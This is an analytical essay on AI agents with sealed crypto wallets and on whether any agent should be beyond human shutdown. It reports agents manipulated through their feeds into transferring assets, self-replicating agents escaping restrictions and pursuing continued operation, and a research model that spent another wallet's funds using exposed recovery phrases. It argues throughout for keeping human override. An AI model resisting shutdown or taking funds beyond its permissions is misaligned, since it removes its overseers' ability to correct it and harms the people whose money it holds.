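If the agent had interests, its savings might matter for its own sake. Nous Research described tee_hee_he's accounts as the AI's property and wrote that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". On this view, the TEE gives the AI property because it lets the AI defend its secrets. The launch post also describes AIs as subjects with their own values and a right to refuse requests that conflict with their interests. Some of this is a joke, since the post calls the agent a pet rock, but the argument is worth answering.

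The case for an agent that no human can control conflates an engineering claim with a moral one. The engineering claim is that a TEE can keep people from reading a password. The moral claim is that the agent is entitled to the account and that taking it back would be wrong. Being able to defend something is neither enough for ownership nor necessary for it, since a burglar with a good safe can defend stolen jewellery and a baby can't defend an inheritance. Hu and Rong draw on a related distinction by Stephen Krasner, a scholar of international relations, between authority, which is a right that others recognise, and control, which can rest on force or technology alone. Ownership is a kind of authority, so the control that a sealed key provides doesn't establish it.

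The moral claim is weak if an agent has no interests. A right to refuse what conflicts with its interests would then be empty, and resetting its password wouldn't wrong it. Qu and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that today's language models are self-conscious, and they adopt the working assumption that the models aren't, which leaves the question open. In AI Rebels' *Agents with Agency*, a podcast with Ropirito, one of tee_hee_he's makers, one speaker responded to the idea that an on-off switch rules out personhood by noting that doctors can stop and restart a human heart. This is a fair reply to one bad argument against AI interests, but it isn't evidence that AI has them.

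Even if language models have interests, tee_hee_he was an odd way to protect them. The password was held by a program that ran on a timer. The language model, which is more likely than that program to have interests, ran on other people's computers and may never have received the password. The makers described no way for the model to stop the timer or give up the account.

There is also a practical case for treating an agent as a legal person, unrelated to its welfare. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal identity, like a company's, so that people could sue an agent and courts could fine it or order it to stop. For this to work, the authorities would need a way to freeze or seize the agent's funds, which would be harder if no human could reach its key.

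### Experiments, art and artificial life

Some builders may want to see what happens. Nous Research called tee_hee_he a "social experiment", and Spore.fun let its agents breed and die out. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents with independent wallets for the same reason, and compare them to Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU, which also began without a profit motive. On this reasoning, an agent's behaviour is most interesting when people leave it alone, and any human power to step in spoils the observation, so the experimenter should give up that power.

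The second premise rests on a confusion between being able to intervene and actually intervening. A biologist who watches bacteria evolve in a flask can throw the flask away at any time, and the results up to that point are still valid. The experimenter needs a trustworthy record that nobody interfered. Unlike bacteria, a language model might behave differently if its instructions mention an off switch. That would justify comparing agents given different instructions, but hardly a general rule against off switches.

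In practice, the experimenters kept some limits. The makers of tee_hee_he set their seven-day release. A developer told Hu and colleagues that Spore.fun had a kill switch, which made the server stop running an agent if the market value of its token fell for two weeks. The rule was automatic, so it is consistent with Hu and Rong's statement that the original developers couldn't terminate the agents. But traders could presumably have triggered it by selling the token.

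Art is different, because irreversibility may be the point. If an artist wants to make something and permanently give up control of it, adding a stop button makes it a different work. That is a real reason to build such an agent, though it doesn't oblige anyone else to accept the risk.

### What the builders worry about

The people Hu and colleagues interviewed also had many doubts. The developer who was glad that coins couldn't be dumped compared the risks to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database", and thought that deployers remained legally responsible for an agent as long as they controlled whether it ran. Another developer described how adversaries had spammed a Spore.fun agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. The sealed hardware couldn't prevent this because the false information came through a feed the agent normally read.

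They disagreed about how hard it would be to stop an agent. A developer at a cloud provider said it was very difficult to prove that an agent had shut down for good and wouldn't start up again elsewhere. A game developer thought most current agents would stop working as soon as someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. Both could be right, since it may be hard to prove that even an easily disrupted agent has shut down for good.

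Several participants wanted to keep some human power. One suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions, and another suggested a group whose members would jointly approve upgrades or freeze the agent. Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch defeats the purpose because it preserves centralised human control. That is true of a secret switch held by one person, but much less clear for a public switch that several people must agree to use and that gives none of them access to the money.

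### Which arguments rule out every override?

Provable limits on the deployer can satisfy followers who want to know who wrote a post, depositors who fear theft and customers who pay an agent for work. The holders of a public stop button could harm these people by shutting the agent down at a bad moment or threatening to, but the button wouldn't let them impersonate the agent or take its funds.

An agent can survive a hostile supplier if it has spare hosts and an open-weight model. It has to be beyond all human control only if it is meant to keep running even if everyone objects, including its own users and the courts. The Ritual Foundation presents this emancipation as an attraction but doesn't explain why users should want it.

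Moral standing wouldn't require putting an agent beyond human control either. People have rights, yet courts can freeze their bank accounts and police can arrest them. If an agent turned out to have interests, it might deserve a fair hearing before anyone shut it down, but that wouldn't require making shutdown impossible.

The remaining cases are art and experiments about loss of control itself. tee_hee_he was part art and part experiment, and its makers could still shut it down.

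## What are the objections, and how are they answered?

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If a company's payment software goes wrong, someone can change the password and phone the bank. An agent with a sealed key on a blockchain has no bank, and no human can change its key. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that a cryptocurrency wallet is therefore a more dangerous thing to give an agent than a bank account. They point to four properties of blockchains:

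- no bank or government can halt a payment or freeze an account;
- nobody can reverse a payment or, in most cases, delete a smart contract;
- addresses carry no names, so it is hard to trace a payment to an agent's owner, or even to tell that an agent made it;
- smart contracts pay out automatically, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

In the main example, someone tells an agent to increase its holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The victims can't get their money back, and investigators may never find out which agent wrote the contract. The contract can keep collecting money after someone shuts the agent down. The agent could also use a smart contract to hire accomplices, who would know it was certain to pay them.

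An attacker can also turn an agent built with good intentions against its users. In their survey, Allen and colleagues cite experiments on ElizaOS, the agent platform, in which false context led an agent to transfer assets to the wrong people. They also warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which could exist because somebody built them that way or because an agent escaped its restrictions and copied itself. Part of the worry is that an agent may pursue money and continued operation whatever its instructions were, because both are useful for almost any goal. In the tests they cite, models could copy themselves on one machine but couldn't complete the whole process on outside servers. Models have improved quickly, so that result may not hold for long. Juels co-edited the survey, so the two warnings aren't independent.

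Most of this applies to any agent with a wallet, whether or not its key is sealed. A deployer who has a copy of the key can't recall a payment either, but can move the remaining funds somewhere safe. Sealing the key removes that remedy and makes an off switch less useful. The makers of tee_hee_he could have shut down a manipulated agent, but not moved its funds. If it had held other people's deposits, shutting it down would have protected the money from a thief but also kept the depositors from getting it back, at least until the program could restart with its key.

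Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchain payments aren't always beyond reach. Exchanges often check identities when people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and programmers can build an "escape hatch" into a smart contract. Whole networks have occasionally intervened too. The victims of a small agent can't count on that, because, as Hu and Fangting (2026) note in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, halting a single contract on Ethereum in 2016 took a disputed change to the entire network.

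A better reply is that the deployer's copy of the key is dangerous too, because the deployer might misuse it or a thief might steal it. But for an agent that reads messages from strangers and holds a lot of money, trusting the deployer not to cheat currently seems safer than trusting the agent not to be fooled.

### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose an agent defrauds somebody who then wants compensation. Hu and Rong trace responsibility through the layers of infrastructure that the agent runs on. The cable company carries encrypted traffic that it can't read. The computers that maintain the blockchain process every valid transaction, whatever its purpose. The owner of the server can't see inside the TEE, and the chip maker can't access it remotely. The agent itself isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Everyone involved has a decent reason to say someone else is responsible, a situation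 that the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands".

Hu and Rong conclude that the usual forms of oversight also fail, because regulators can't find anyone able to carry out an order and auditors can't inspect the agent. But they don't distinguish between inspecting an agent and stopping it. A court could order a server's owner to stop a virtual machine even if the owner can't read what is inside it.

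The critics are also too pessimistic about audits. A certificate identifies the program, and anyone can audit a program whose code is public. For private code, Allen and colleagues describe a method in which a language model inside a TEE reads the code and issues a score tied to the code's hash, though they leave open whether this audit would catch code written to fool it. The accountability problem is worst when an agent can move between many hosts and nobody knows who launched it, but tee_hee_he had one host and six credited creators.

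Even if the people behind an agent can be found, the law may not hold them responsible. Allen and colleagues discuss US rules on money transmission, the business of moving other people's money. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that deals with money laundering, decided that exchanges and administrators of virtual currencies were money transmitters but ordinary users weren't. Regulators have therefore concentrated on the places where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that keeps its own key and pays other agents directly may never use one.

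In 2019 FinCEN extended the category to mixers, services that hide where coins came from, and US prosecutors relied on this in their case over the mixer Tornado Cash. According to Allen and colleagues, the argument depends much more on who keeps a service running than on who wrote its code. If an agent pays for and runs a service without human direction, it's unclear who counts as the operator. A deployer who gave up all control might then be safer from this law than one who kept an off switch, which would create a harmful incentive to give up control.

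Developers can still be liable under other laws. Qu and colleagues mention a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers. But as an agent changes its own methods and copies itself, a harmful act becomes harder to trace to anyone's original design.

That is why Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, which would let victims sue the agent itself. The law could also require the agent to carry insurance or post a bond. They worry that deployers would use the agent's legal status to avoid liability, by launching a risky agent, taking the profits and leaving victims to sue an agent with no money. So they would keep the people who enable or benefit from an agent liable too, especially if those people skipped required safeguards. A bond works quite well with sealed keys,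 because an outside party can hold it and pay victims without touching the agent's wallet. However, it covers damage only up to its amount, and somebody has to make the deployer post it.

A responsible owner can also die. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, and looked for ways to defeat it. In their scenarios, thieves could forge proof of an owner's death and inherit the agents, an heir would have a motive for murder, and an agent could hire people to pose as its owner. This design fiction doesn't show that any of these things will happen, but it does show how much a mandatory-owner rule depends on good identity checks.

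### An agent that pays its own bills

Most programs eventually stop because somebody stops paying for them. An agent that earns its own income wouldn't have this limit as long as it met Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, which requires expected revenue to at least cover operating costs.

In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 small jobs a week at $20 each, and clients pay only for work they accept. It spends $500 on model calls, $100 on tools, $50 on servers, $10 on fees and $140 on failed attempts. That totals $800, so it breaks even if clients accept 40 jobs. With a 2.5% success rate, it would earn an average of $50 a week and lose $750. With a 41.3% success rate, it would earn an average of $826 and make a $26 profit, but a 10% rise in the price of model calls would turn that into a $24 loss.

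The two success rates are real, though they come from larger projects. The lower one, the October 2025 Remote Labor Index result that Qu and colleagues relied on, is now badly out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort, produced work judged at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3% of projects.

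Even so, the new score doesn't show that an agent could make a living. In the test, the agent receives a project, so it doesn't have to find a client, agree a price or collect the money. Anyone can also rent the same model, so competition will probably push the price of whatever the model does well towards the cost of running it. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to push down freelancers' wages, and the same pressure would reduce the agents' income.

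They found no thorough test that measures revenue and cost together. They cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run. Running that model for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. But the two figures come from different systems, and the source for the earnings is a LinkedIn post.

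An agent may not need to make a profit, because admirers or holders of its token can pay its bills. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when its money runs out, and that anyone can restart it years later by topping up its wallet.

One objection is that hosting companies and governments could shut such agents out. Qu and colleagues think central control would make the agents rarer without eliminating them, because an agent can spread over several providers and countries. They suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing and, in sensitive settings, asking users to prove they are human. These measures would also inconvenience honest automated businesses, but they don't require anyone to break into a TEE.

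The need for income could also make an agent behave worse. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds*, reports that an OpenAI research model ran out of money during a task, found publicly exposed recovery phrases, and used them to spend from another wallet. The coins belonged to a test network, so the loss was trivial. But an agent that had to earn its own survival, as this model did not, would run short of money more often.

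### Should anyone build them?

Some critics want to avoid these risks rather than manage them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the more ways it has to harm them. They rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, and could use that freedom to override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

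By this definition tee_hee_he was far from fully autonomous, whatever its makers called it, because a timer started the model and fixed code handled the text it returned. An agent that writes its own code on its owner's laptop, by contrast, could be fully autonomous without a sealed key. The general argument still applies to sealed keys, since sealing a key is a way of giving up control. Mitchell and colleagues base that argument on a review of research, product descriptions and industry surveys, not on a count of actual harms, and they find that more autonomy can also make agents more helpful. Their evidence therefore supports caution more strongly than an absolute rule.

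Vitalik Buterin, who has long promoted systems that no single party controls, objected to Automaton, a project that came much closer to the self-funding agent. According to CryptoRank, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton on 17 February 2026, saying it was the first AI that could fund, improve and copy itself with no human involved. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) describes the idea that agents will hold assets, trade and pay for their own computing in a loop that needs no human approval.

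Buterin replied two days later, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog reported that he thought lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world. He said the longer distance produces "slop" instead of solutions to people's problems for now, and raises the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

Wen's side can answer the complaint about slop by saying that an agent that has to find paying customers gets feedback from humans. COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis, quotes the project's tagline, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Wen's rule would weed out useless agents more reliably than harmful ones, because customers report only on whether they like what they bought. Fraud victims also supply revenue, and people harmed by somebody else's purchase supply no feedback.

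Politicians have begun to make the broader argument. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that covers human oversight and independent checks. Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, a much larger issue than a sealed password. Such a rule would seem to forbid an agent that nobody could stop, but not one its makers could shut down.

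Defenders of these experiments can reply that people can still switch off today's agents. That was true of tee_hee_he, and it is a good reason not to panic about a joke account. But it doesn't support building the next agent without an off switch, because it assumes that people can switch the agent off.

They can also say that small public experiments reveal problems while the stakes are low. In the tee_hee_he experiment, traders rushed to buy an unauthorised token within hours, and X reportedly suspended the account. But the experiment could have revealed both problems without locking its makers out. Experiments also spread the methods they test, and two projects had adopted this one by the end of December 2024. On balance, a small experiment with published code and an end date seems worth the risk. The case for it weakens as the model becomes more capable or the wallet holds more money.

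The last reply is that a ban wouldn't stop anonymous deployers. Qu and colleagues agree that some people would ignore the law, especially if launching an agent is cheap. But few laws are obeyed by everyone, and a ban could still keep out large companies and their money. It might also drive away the developers who sign their work and publish their code, leaving only those who don't. Since Qu and colleagues think that even a few agents that can copy themselves could do disproportionate harm, rules for hosts and exchanges look more useful than a ban on deployers alone.

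### Designs in between

Developers have a middle option between a human with all the keys and an agent that nobody can touch. In *AESP*, Wang (2026) proposes agents that are "economically capable but never economically sovereign". The software checks each payment against eight rules, such as a spending limit and a list of approved recipients, and sends anything unusual to the owner, who can freeze the agent at any time. These controls fail if the agent can reach the signing functions directly. The design also doesn't protect depositors from the owner, who holds the master key.

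Other designs can keep the deployer away from the money while limiting what the agent can do:

| Design | What it keeps of the case for sealed keys | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Timed release | Proof, until a set date, that only the program can use the account | Correction before that date, and proof after it |
| Spending cap | Exclusive custody of the key | Large or urgent payments |
| Automatic suspension | Exclusive custody, with no human at the switch | Continuous operation, since false alarms can stop the agent |
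| Seizable funds | Protection from theft by the deployer | Independence from courts and whoever issues the money |
| Public override | Protection from theft and secret changes | Survival if the holders of the override agree to stop the agent |

Timed release, which tee_hee_he used for its accounts, limits how long a mistake can last. That works for a joke account, where a week of mistakes does little harm, but it's nearly useless for a wallet, because a manipulated agent can empty one in minutes.

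A spending cap addresses that problem only by slowing the losses. Suppose an agent has $10,000 and can spend $100 a day. An attacker who fools it needs 100 days to take everything, which helps only if somebody notices and can do something about it. A thief who extracts the key from the TEE can also ignore a cap that is part of the agent's program, but not one enforced by a smart-contract wallet.

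Allen and colleagues suggest combining caps with "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up or it departs from its declared behaviour. Stock exchanges halt trading in a similar way. But an attacker could trigger a circuit breaker to stop the agent, or avoid triggering it by patiently staying just below the threshold. Someone also has to decide when the agent may start again.

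The companies that issue USDC and Tether, two cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar, can already freeze tokens in anyone's wallet, and Allen and colleagues note that they do so to enforce sanctions. If an agent kept its money in these tokens, a court could still have the money frozen even though the agent's deployer couldn't take it. The agent could avoid this by swapping the tokens for ether, so its wallet would have to refuse such trades. Marino and Juels also suggest that issuers ask for human approval of suspicious payments, though they worry that an agent could trick people into approving them.

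A public override would preserve the most independence for the agent. Several named people could jointly pause the agent's wallet but not redirect its money, and the blockchain would record each pause. Depositors would also need a way to withdraw during a long pause. Otherwise, they would lose access to their money, just as they would if the key were lost. Hu and Rong ask how such a system could tell legitimate interventions from illegitimate ones without bringing back the trusted intermediaries its builders wanted to remove. It probably can't, but it can show users who the intermediaries are and limit their powers.
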